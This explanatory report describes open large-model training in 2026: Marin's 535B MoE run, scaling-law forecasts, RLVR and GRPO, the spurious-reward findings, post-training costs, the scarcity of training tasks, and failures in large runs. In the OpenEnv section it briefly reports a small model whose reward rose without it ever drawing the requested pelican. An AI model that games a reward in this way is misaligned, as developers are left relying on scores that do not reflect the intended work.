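In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and published its training logs live (Huxiu, *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月*, 2026). Marin's first large model had 8 billion parameters. Hall writes that it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests of base models.

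Computation grew less than total parameters did. By the rule of six, the 535B run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over twice as much as the larger Olmo 3 model. Apertus 70B, a fully open dense model that Swiss universities released in 2025, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Open Athena calls its run the largest "open and live" one in history. That may well be true of runs that outsiders could follow as they happened, but it isn't the largest open run by computation.

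### Fitting the model to the chips and the deadline

The team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on 15 July and wanted to train the best model it could by December. Dial, who led the design, writes that this left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Before training began, the team had to move all its training software from Google's TPUs to Nvidia hardware.

The chips and the time were fixed, so the team could do more computation only by using the chips more efficiently. Every week it asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than launching the run immediately. A week is about 9% of an 80-day run, so a delay was worthwhile only if it made the remaining 73 days nearly 10% faster. The team could also keep tuning after the launch, which was a reason not to wait.

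With a fixed amount of computation, a model with more active parameters must be trained on less text. The same computation could have trained a model with 46 billion active parameters on 9 trillion tokens. But a model with fewer active parameters takes less computation to run, which matters in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate many attempts.

Memory limits the model's total size. According to Wojdyla, the team first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, the largest it could train with FSDP inside one rack of chips. Expert parallelism let the team add about 50% more parameters without changing the number of active parameters.

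Dial was cautious about new design ideas. Marin's model was intended to approach the frontier, so its value would fall only gradually as its quality dropped, unlike that of a model intended as users' first choice, which is worth little unless it is the best available. A failed run would therefore have done far more harm than a slightly worse architecture. The team had already trained two smaller MoE models without a loss spike, and Dial wanted a strong reason for any large departure from those designs.

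### Predicting the loss with small runs

To forecast the result of a large run, developers train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. The curve, called a scaling law, usually has this form:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is the computation, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used. The developer estimates E, A and α from the small runs.

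For example, suppose three small runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, end at losses of 2.30, 2.14 and 2.01. The loss fell by 0.16 and then by 0.13, or about four-fifths as much. If this pattern continues, the next two tenfold increases will lower it by about 0.10 and 0.08, so a run with 100 times the computation of the third should end at about 1.83.

This works only if the large run is tuned as well as the small ones. Marin's team therefore fitted a formula for the learning rate too. For most of the model's matrices, it is:

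learning rate = 0.38 × tokens^−0.346 × width^−0.345 × √(tokens per step)

The model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it, is 6,144. Under the formula, doubling either the training text or the width lowers the learning rate by about 21%, while doubling the batch size raises it by about 41%. For this run, the formula gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0033. A team with such a formula doesn't have to guess a learning rate from someone else's models, though the formula may not hold for a different architecture or optimizer.

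Marin improvised more when it trained its earlier 8-billion-parameter model. According to the project's retrospective, the team increased the batch size from about 4 million tokens to 16 million, on a schedule it made up as training progressed. The 535B run used a batch size of 46.1 million tokens throughout.

For the 535B run, the team trained a "scaling ladder" of four MoE models. Huxiu reports that the smallest had 1.6 billion parameters, 61 million of them active, and the largest had 27.7 billion, about 1.2 billion of them active. The ladder used about 1% as much computation as the final run and exposed an instability, which the team fixed before the launch.

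The ladder also predicted the loss at each point in training, so the engineers could spot a fault early instead of several trillion tokens later. In some of the small models, the gradients grew for the first 40% of training and shrank again as the learning rate fell, so the same pattern in the large run would not have been a reason to stop it. If a serious problem appeared in the first quarter of training, the team planned to shorten the run and adjust the learning rate schedule to match.

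### The public forecast

Marin had already publicly registered forecasts for smaller runs. One was for the largest model in Delphi, a set of dense models that the team built to study scaling. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that this forecast came from runs that used 300 times less computation. Another forecast was for a 129-billion-parameter MoE model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252, and the model achieved a lower loss. The table also includes Snowball, the MoE model that Open Athena released in October.

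| Run | Parameters (active) | Tokens | FLOP | Final loss compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi's largest | 25 billion (all) | 0.6 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 0.2% |
| 129B-A16B | 129 billion (16 billion) | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1% |

Loss falls so slowly at the end of a long run that even a 1% error is significant. In the example above, 1% of the final loss is about 0.018, and lowering the loss by that much would take roughly 80% more computation. Delphi's error of 0.2% is therefore a much better result than an error of 1%.

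For the 535B model, Open Athena predicted the score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. The Paloma score is a better target than the training loss, which also depends on the training text. Dial notes that Snowball's training loss was lower partly because its text included more code.

The forecast again came from runs about 300 times smaller. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. That makes the forecast a weaker test of the scaling law, since a better result than predicted could come from either the mid-run improvements or an error in the law.

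### Choosing 18 trillion tokens

The team also used small runs to choose the training text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for what is evidently this model. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a few organizations such as Ai2, Nvidia and Hugging Face. It removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 14 billion tokens in documents that contained benchmark answers, which left about 23 trillion.

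The software sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics and five levels of quality, making 200 groups. The team then chose a mixture of these groups much as the Olmo team had, by training just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures. An open project can therefore assemble enough text for a run of this length without running its own crawler.

As with Snowball, anyone repeating the work has to download the datasets from their creators. Some creators delete documents when authors ask them to, and a later run would then use slightly different text. Held accepts this loss of reproducibility so that the creators keep control of their data.

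### Expert parallelism and dropped tokens

Wojdyla's figures make it possible to estimate how much traffic the team saved by moving tokens between chips instead of the experts' weights.

Experts account for about 97% of the parameters in the 360-billion-parameter design. If their share is similar in the larger model, each of its 48 layers has about 10.8 billion expert parameters, which is 21.6 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. With FSDP, each chip would have to collect nearly all of that for every layer.

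With expert parallelism, each chip starts a step with 65,536 tokens and sends each one to 8 experts. The model first compresses a token's 6,144 numbers to 3,072, which halves the traffic. For one layer, a chip sends about:

65,536 × 8 × 3,072 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.2 GB

Returning the results adds another 3.2 GB, for a total of 6.4 GB instead of 21.6 GB. The chip also doesn't need spare memory for a whole layer's experts. At 16 bytes per parameter, the full training state takes almost 8 TiB, so a complete copy of the model fits in one rack, which has 64 working chips and 11.6 TiB of memory. Links within a rack are 18 times as fast as those between racks.

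The team found no existing implementation of expert parallelism that ran well enough on Nvidia chips with JAX, the Google library it uses, so it wrote its own. This version reserves a fixed amount of space for incoming tokens and drops the excess when too many are routed to the same experts. Reserving more space would reduce the number of dropped tokens, but it would use more memory and waste computation on empty slots.

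Here, a dropped token misses one expert in one layer. It still goes through its other experts and the two that all tokens share, which do about a third of the expert arithmetic. Each token is normally assigned to 8 routed experts in each of 48 layers, for a total of 384 assignments. Wojdyla reports that the software dropped 3.4% of these assignments, or about 13 per token, at an MFU of 21.5%.

Longer passages cause more dropped assignments. Huxiu reports that in earlier tests, the share rose from about 7% to about 40% when the team lengthened the passages from 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Tokens from the same passage tend to go to similar experts, and a step of 46.1 million tokens contains about 11,300 short passages but about 700 long ones. The team therefore began with passages of 4,096 tokens and moved to longer ones later.

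During the run, the engineers also switched to a "ragged" form of expert parallelism, which allows transfers of different sizes. Wojdyla's two percentages date from September and may apply to only part of the training.

Despite its low MFU, the 129-billion-parameter MoE model was still well ahead of Marin's dense recipe. Hall puts its theoretical speedup over the dense recipe at 6.7 times. The actual speedup on TPUs was 3.6 times, because the MoE model used the chips less efficiently.

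### Checking the computation and the cost

The hardware gives a second estimate of the computation, to compare with the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the rule of six. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 80 days is about 6.9 million seconds:

768 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.215 × (6.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 15% higher, probably because the run didn't use all 768 chips. Huxiu reports that the run used 11 racks, and its batch of 46.1 million tokens per step is 11 times the batch that Wojdyla gives for one rack of 64 chips. With 11 racks, or 704 chips, the hardware estimate falls to 2.6 × 10²⁴. The reported plan of 2.7 × 10²⁴ was for 18.75 trillion tokens and also comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ when scaled down to 18 trillion.

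The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the chips. The same computation on rented H100s would cost about $5 million at the November 2026 price and an MFU of 40%, or about $9.5 million at an MFU of 21.5%. These figures leave out salaries, test runs and post-training.

Marin's earlier models relied on computing power that Google donated. The project has shown that ten people can do a training run of this size, but it hasn't yet had to raise the money for one.

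### The result so far

Pretraining finished 26 days before 1 December, the date Open Athena had announced. Two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the predictions and going "almost boringly well". That early report is encouraging, but it covers less than a fifth of the training.

By early December 2026, Open Athena did not appear to have published the final weights, an evaluation of the finished model, or a comparison of the final Paloma score with its forecast. Even a score that beat the forecast would be weak evidence of how well the model can write software or use tools, which depends heavily on post-training.

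## How did reasoning-model training spread so quickly?

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper describing the method. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had a small version running on two GPUs.

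Reasoning-model training spread quickly because the method is simple and good base models were already free. It is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from Ai2's 2024 Tülu 3 project. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

### One round of RLVR

1. The generator, a copy of the model running in software built for fast text generation, writes several attempts at each task.
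2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code, and gives it a reward.
3. The framework computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other attempts at the same task.
4. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
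5. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator, and the next round begins.

DeepSeek computed the advantage with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, call the open-source standard:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets 2 right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The trainer raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, including tokens in any bad steps that didn't prevent a right answer. Over many tasks, the steps that tend to lead to right answers gain the most probability.

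If the model gets 7 of 8 attempts right, the wrong attempt has an advantage of −2.65 and each right one has +0.38. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The model therefore learns only from tasks it solves some of the time, and those tasks change as it improves.

GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one round can move a token's probability, typically to about 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 5% reaches its upper limit at 6%, but a token at 90% can never reach its upper limit because that would be 108%.

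PPO, the older standard method, needs a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves memory and leaves less to tune.

### Why generation takes most of the time

A model has to generate an attempt one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but during training the chips can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once.

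Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) works out the time for a typical round of 512 attempts, 8 at each of 64 tasks, on a single H100:

| Length of each attempt | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 tokens | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 tokens | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

By the rule of six, the same chip running at an MFU of 40% would take a little over two hours to train the larger model on the longest attempts. So generation would take over 60% of the round even if the system used every attempt and never waited for a slow one.

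Real systems do worse. Chen and colleagues measured several runs on coding tasks, in which the model edits files and runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer. In one run, they gave the generator 192 H200 chips and the trainer 64, and the trainer still spent 30% of its time waiting. Attempts varied so much in length that the system started more than it needed and threw away 60% of them. In another run, the tasks were so easy that the model solved 55% of them on every attempt, which made those attempts useless for training, and the trainer sat idle 74% of the time.

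The sandboxes can also fail. When the team tried to run 960 attempts at once, exceeding its account limits with the sandbox provider, some sandboxes took an hour to start.

### How the open frameworks divide the work

The simplest design alternates between generating attempts and training on them, using the same chips for both. Its main weakness is that everything has to wait for the slowest attempt to finish. Hugging Face surveyed 16 open libraries and found that they had all converged on running generation and training continuously on separate chips.

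The generator then works with slightly outdated weights. A small lag is tolerable, but attempts from a model that is too old can make training unstable, so most frameworks limit how far the generator can run ahead. In their largest runs, Chen and colleagues allowed a lead of 16 training steps.

Half of the surveyed libraries use Ray, a free, general-purpose tool for running connected programs across a cluster. Many generate text with vLLM, which is also free.

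| Framework | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | Generation and training take turns, as of March 2026 |
| OpenRLHF | Ray coordinates vLLM, which generates, and FSDP, which trains |
| verl (ByteDance) | Ray; the generator can run several batches ahead, up to a limit |
| SkyRL (NovaSky) | Ray; also a limited queue of batches |
| slime (Tsinghua) | Ray; the generator runs one batch ahead or continuously, and can save unfinished attempts for later |
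| prime-rl (Prime Intellect) | Plain Python coordinates vLLM and FSDP; tasks come from a shared online hub |

The guide *OpenRLHF & NeMo-RL Internals* recommends TRL to people who have never read reinforcement learning code, but not for large training runs. Prime Intellect designed prime-rl for models with over a trillion parameters on more than 1,000 GPUs, according to *prime rl*, a copy of the project's documentation. The best design depends on how long the model's attempts are and how often it uses tools.

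### From R1 to the first replications

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, with no example solutions. It used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its output as hard to read, with languages mixed together. For R1, the company started with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a broader set of data that included its own best answers, and ran reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek released the weights but not the training code or data.

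*TinyZero* (2025), the Berkeley project by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, copied the R1-Zero stage on a small scale. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 5 and 14 can make 24 as 14 + 2 × 5. A program can generate such puzzles endlessly and check any answer instantly. The team used verl and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and its script for the 3-billion-parameter version needs two GPUs.

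Hugging Face started Open-R1 in the same month to rebuild the parts of the pipeline that DeepSeek had kept private. Much of its early work was collecting R1's solutions to mathematics problems and fine-tuning Qwen models on them. This method, called distillation, trains one model to imitate another's output. It needs no reinforcement learning and can work very well. *OpenThoughts*, a project to build public reasoning data, used distillation to train a 32-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

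In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University showed that outsiders could also run the reinforcement learning at a large scale. *DAPO* (2025) reports a score of 50 on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, starting from the Qwen2.5 32B base model. That beat DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning run on the same base model and took half as many training steps. The team released its dataset and its code, which was built on verl. It also changed GRPO in ways that follow from the arithmetic above. It discarded tasks whose attempts were all right or all wrong, and it raised the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could increase more.

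Within two months of R1's release, then, anyone with enough GPUs could download a working version of the whole loop.

### Models that improve under random rewards

A result from June 2025 made these successes harder to interpret. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the checker with a coin toss. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

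With the same trick, Meta's Llama models and Ai2's OLMo 2 usually either did not improve or got worse. Many papers of the period had tested new training methods only on Qwen, so some of their reported gains may have had little to do with the methods.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it can't run. The model did this in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% after. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. But if those two rates had stayed the same, the shift to 90% would have raised the score by only about 8 points, so more frequent use of code can't explain most of the 21-point gain.

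Researchers still disagree about the rest. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. They argue that random rewards raise and lower each token's probability about equally, but the upper limit holds back only tokens that start with a low probability. Over many rounds, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the opposing view is that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models gain because random rewards do them less damage.

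Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on newly generated calculations, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, are consistent with this explanation. Rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

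Memorization doesn't explain everything either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems and in OLMo 2. They used OLMo 2's public checkpoints to look for when in training the effect appears. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. Once mid-training began, random rewards could produce large gains.

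They then gave two OLMo 2 checkpoints exactly the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training:

| Source of the attempts | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

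Since the training data was identical within each row, the difference must come from the models. Results varied a lot between runs, and the best run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%. Performance improved even when the team replaced the questions with random tokens, as long as the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning.

This suggests that short reinforcement learning runs mostly bring out abilities that a model acquired earlier. DAPO and TinyZero both started from Qwen2.5 models, and the AIME 2024 questions were public before Alibaba released those models. DAPO's score still shows that its method beat DeepSeek's from the same starting point, but it is much weaker evidence that the training taught the model to reason. Many papers also skipped a simpler check. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least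 beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no extra training.

The replications spread quickly partly because Alibaba had already done the expensive work of training a strong base model. A team using the same code on a weak base model would have made little progress.

### Open post-training in late 2026

Training a model to solve mathematics problems is now a small part of post-training. Developers also want models that can fix software, search the web and use other tools over many steps. Three recent open projects show the progress outsiders have made in training such models.

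The most complete example is Marin's Snowball, released in October 2026. The team built its own system on top of SkyRL and Harbor, a free program for running agents in test environments. It made more than 100 post-trained versions of the model, 14 of which are the release or its ancestors. They are linked by a form of preference tuning, fine-tuning, RLVR, and merging, which combines the parameters of several models. Most versions got worse on at least one test even when they improved overall. The public family tree includes every version, so others can also see the ones that did not lead to the release.

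In the project's own tests, Snowball performed about as well as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Feuer says this puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball's average rank among comparable models was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93 (lower is better), a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, concentrated on data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on 100,000 recorded attempts at computer tasks, which raised its average on seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. The best earlier model trained from the same base on open data scored 40.9%. Another open-weight model, GLM-4.7, generated the attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at the tasks, but training on its attempts gave the worst results of the five models they tried as sources.

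The team ran reinforcement learning only on an 8-billion-parameter model because it lacked the computing power for more. The main run took about 46 hours on 24 A100 chips, or 1,100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,000 at $1.79 per GPU-hour. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3 8B, the model's average on three core tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%, because it almost never succeeded and so had little to learn from. After some fine-tuning on example attempts, the same training raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%. But on the wider set of seven tests, the resulting model scored only half a point higher than one fine-tuned on 100,000 examples without reinforcement learning.

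On 1 December 2026, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers research questions by searching for documents and reading them. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, it beats the best earlier open agent of this kind by an average of 9.7 points across ten tests. A single training run can involve 10 million searches, and commercial web search for the first DR Tulu cost about $5,000 per run. For the new model, Ai2 downloaded the relevant pages in advance and let the model search those. In its experiments, this cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for results per attempt from 186 seconds to less than one. The trained model works just as well on the live web.

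### Is post-training moving out of reach again?

In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert argued that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023 (Lambert, 2026). Lambert worked on post-training for Tülu and Olmo and now runs a nonprofit that needs funding for open post-training. He therefore has an interest in the argument, but the figures he presents are striking.

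SemiAnalysis estimates that between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while the share used for post-training rose from 5% to 55%. Microsoft measured a million attempts at tasks in one day of its own reinforcement learning. The median mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 exchanges with the environment. Many tasks also need another language model to grade the results, which takes more computing power.

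The recipes have also become more complicated. Lambert describes a common 2026 approach in which developers train a separate specialist model for each domain, such as coding or mathematics, and then train a single model to learn from all the specialists. A laboratory that does this must pay for many post-training runs to get one finished model.

Small teams can still do useful work by picking one skill and a small model, as DR Tulu 2 shows. Lambert's point applies to teams that want a model that is good at everything. The reinforcement learning in OpenThoughts-Agent's main run used about 1% as many GPU-hours as Ai2's extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think, and Olmo was itself a modest project by the standards of large companies.

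### Why training tasks are scarce

More money for chips wouldn't solve the shortage of public training tasks. People put documents on the web for their own reasons, but, as Hall explains, nobody had a similar reason to store tasks in a form that a model can attempt thousands of times.

Such a task needs an environment, a goal, tools and a grader. It also has to start from exactly the same state every time. An email asking a colleague to sort out a supplier's invoice contains the goal, but not the accounts, the supplier's replies or a way to judge the colleague's work.

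Software comes closest, because programmers already save old versions of their code, describe problems in writing and write automatic tests. Even so, most of what they save is unusable. The makers of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects:

| Step | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Collect proposed changes | about 90,000 |
| Keep accepted changes linked to a described problem and a test | 11,407 |
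| Keep those whose software still runs | 2,294 |

Only about 2.5% remained. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these, and the reviewers flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems. OpenAI kept 500 as "verified", but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken.

A faulty task does more harm in reasoning-model training than a bad web page does in pretraining. If the task's tests reject correct solutions, the model learns to avoid those solutions.

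Raoof and colleagues also found that the number of different tasks limits progress. When they enlarged their dataset from about 32,000 examples to 100,000 by recording more attempts at the same tasks, the results stopped improving. The choice of tasks mattered even more. They compared 95 sources of tasks using 10,000 examples from each, and scores on a set of software tasks ranged from 0% to 32% depending on the source.

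### Efforts to build a public stock of tasks

One obstacle is that each training framework expects tasks in its own format. Meta and Hugging Face started OpenEnv in October 2025 to provide a common format. Any framework can use the same few commands to start a task, submit an action and receive the result, whether the task is playing a word game or using a calendar (PyTorchKR, *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류*, 2026). In October 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body within the Linux Foundation.

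OpenEnv saves developers from rewriting connections, but someone still has to create each task and its grader. OpenEnv's maintainers warn that this is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The reward went up because the model got better at the bicycle's structure, but it never drew the pelican.

Prime Intellect has addressed the number of tasks more directly, with a collection of 365,000, about 160 times as many as the original SWE-bench. How much the collection helps will depend on how many tasks have reliable graders and how much the tasks differ, since a thousand variations on one bug may teach a model little more than ten would.

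Training on variations of the same questions helps to some extent. Raoof and colleagues found that one of their best sources was a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, but it had only 997 questions. They used a language model to rewrite these into more than 21,000 versions, and the trained model kept improving up to 100,000 examples, even though the underlying problems stayed the same.

Ai2 has gone further and automated the production of new tasks. DR-Anything, the system behind DR Tulu 2, takes a collection of documents and a few starting facts or questions, and produces research questions, grading criteria and a private search engine. At least for research, this makes it possible to turn the web's documents into tasks. In Ai2's experiments, as few as 100 questions were enough to improve a model on a new kind of research task.

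## Which skills does published code leave out?

Published code leaves out most of what engineers do during a training run. They have to notice problems that produce no error message, work out whether the fault lies in the chips, the data or the code, and decide whether to repair the run or start again. Before the run, they have to choose which experiments deserve computing time. People learn these skills, usually called tacit know-how, mostly by training models.

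The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how they do it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was public, but no laboratory got a laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

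Collins later distinguished knowledge that people can't put into words from knowledge that nobody has yet written down or that its owners keep to themselves. A good manual can spread unwritten knowledge, but not the kind that people can't put into words. The records of large training runs suggest that much of the know-how involved could have been written down but hadn't been.

### Keeping thousands of chips working

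The chips in a training run must synchronize at every step, so one failure usually stops them all. In late 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B in an attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the run needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months on 992 A100 chips, and they estimate more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. Lockwood estimates from the run's speed and total computation that it was making progress only 52% to 59% of the time. Meta released the engineers' 114-page logbook.

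The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers then returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They had to choose the checkpoint carefully, looking for one after which the last layer's activations shrank instead of growing. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but it soon stopped making progress, so they went back to AdamW.

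BigScience had a worse start with BLOOM. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes several months spent on a 104-billion-parameter model that never trained properly. The main cause was a 2-byte number format called FP16, which can't hold numbers above about 65,500, so even the result of 300 times 300 is too large. The team trained the final 176-billion-parameter model in BF16, another 2-byte format that covers a much larger range with less precision. Engineers at Nvidia and Microsoft had reached the same conclusion from their own large run, and Hugging Face thanks them for practical advice before and during training. This is close to what Collins saw with lasers. But BF16 has since become a standard choice in training frameworks, so newcomers can avoid the problem without knowing about it.

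Two years later, Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2021–22) | 992 A100s | More than 100 restarts after hardware failures in two months | At least 35 manual restarts |
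| BLOOM (2022) | 384 A100s | One or two GPU failures a week | Usually one person watching |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 16,000 H100s | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | Significant manual work three times |

Meta used 16 times as many chips as for OPT but needed far less manual work, because software did most of what engineers had done by hand. Training made progress more than 90% of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days, which a small team can handle if restarts are automatic.

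Some hardware faults are still hard to find. One slow chip can delay thousands of others without failing, and Meta had to write its own tools to locate such chips. Six of the interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error.

### A fault that the loss curve didn't show

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company trained its 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3. Although the team had trained several models before and had tested every planned change in short runs, training speed collapsed within hours of the launch on 384 H100s.

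The shared storage system was nearly full and had begun moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to slower storage, so the team copied all of it to every machine. A replacement machine would then have needed an hour and a half to load its copy, so the team kept a spare machine ready. But the speed still dropped at intervals. The team reproduced the drops on a single machine, which ruled out a failing chip or cable, and found that they got worse when it raised the planned number of training steps. Nanotron's data loader was building an index that grew with the length of the run. The test runs had been too short to reveal this.

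After the team replaced the loader and fixed a shuffling problem, training ran smoothly for two days, with the loss falling and test scores rising. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the scores were lower than those of SmolLM2, the company's previous model, at the same point in its training. SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mix, so the new model should have been ahead.

The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and data, so few possible causes remained. One was tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix between chips and which SmolLM2 had not needed. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it was clearly worse. Both chips in each pair had used the same random seed, so the two parts of a split matrix started with related values instead of independent ones, which took a couple of lines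 of code to fix.

The team found the bug within a day of noticing the low scores and restarted the run. At the speed the team reports, training on the lost trillion tokens had taken about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $60,000 at the November 2026 price. Without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints, the team might have trained for the full month, ended up with a disappointing model, and not known why. An outsider who had downloaded Nanotron would have got the bug too.

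Post-training had silent faults too. When staff asked an early version of the model to talk like a pirate, it did not. A bug had deleted the custom instructions, such as which character to play, from every training example. Fixing the bug did not change the test scores, so the team would not have found it from the scores.

### Repair the run or start again?

Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training because the fault had affected the model's parameters from the beginning and the model had trained on only 9% of the planned text. Marin faced a harder choice with its 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team was down to one full-time research engineer, with some guidance from PhD students.

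The run had many more loss spikes than Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. Marin published the loss curve during training. According to Marin's log, some outsiders warned that the run was already doomed, while others the team trusted thought it was probably fine because the loss recovered quickly after each spike.

The team capped the gradients more tightly and limited unusually large changes to the parameters. On a tip from someone who had worked on OLMo, it also began skipping steps that looked dangerous. These measures softened the spikes at best. After 80,000 steps, the loss jumped and didn't return to its earlier level. Rebuilding the optimizer's stored data helped for a few thousand steps. Switching to Muon also looked promising at first, then failed.

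QK-Norm finally stopped the loss spikes. It keeps attention scores from growing too large by rescaling the vectors that the attention mechanism compares. The team had known about it but thought it unnecessary, because trial runs with up to 70 billion parameters had been stable without it. The team added it to the partly trained model and continued training. The loss rose briefly, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens. Restarting would have discarded 2.7 trillion tokens of training, about 42% of the eventual total.

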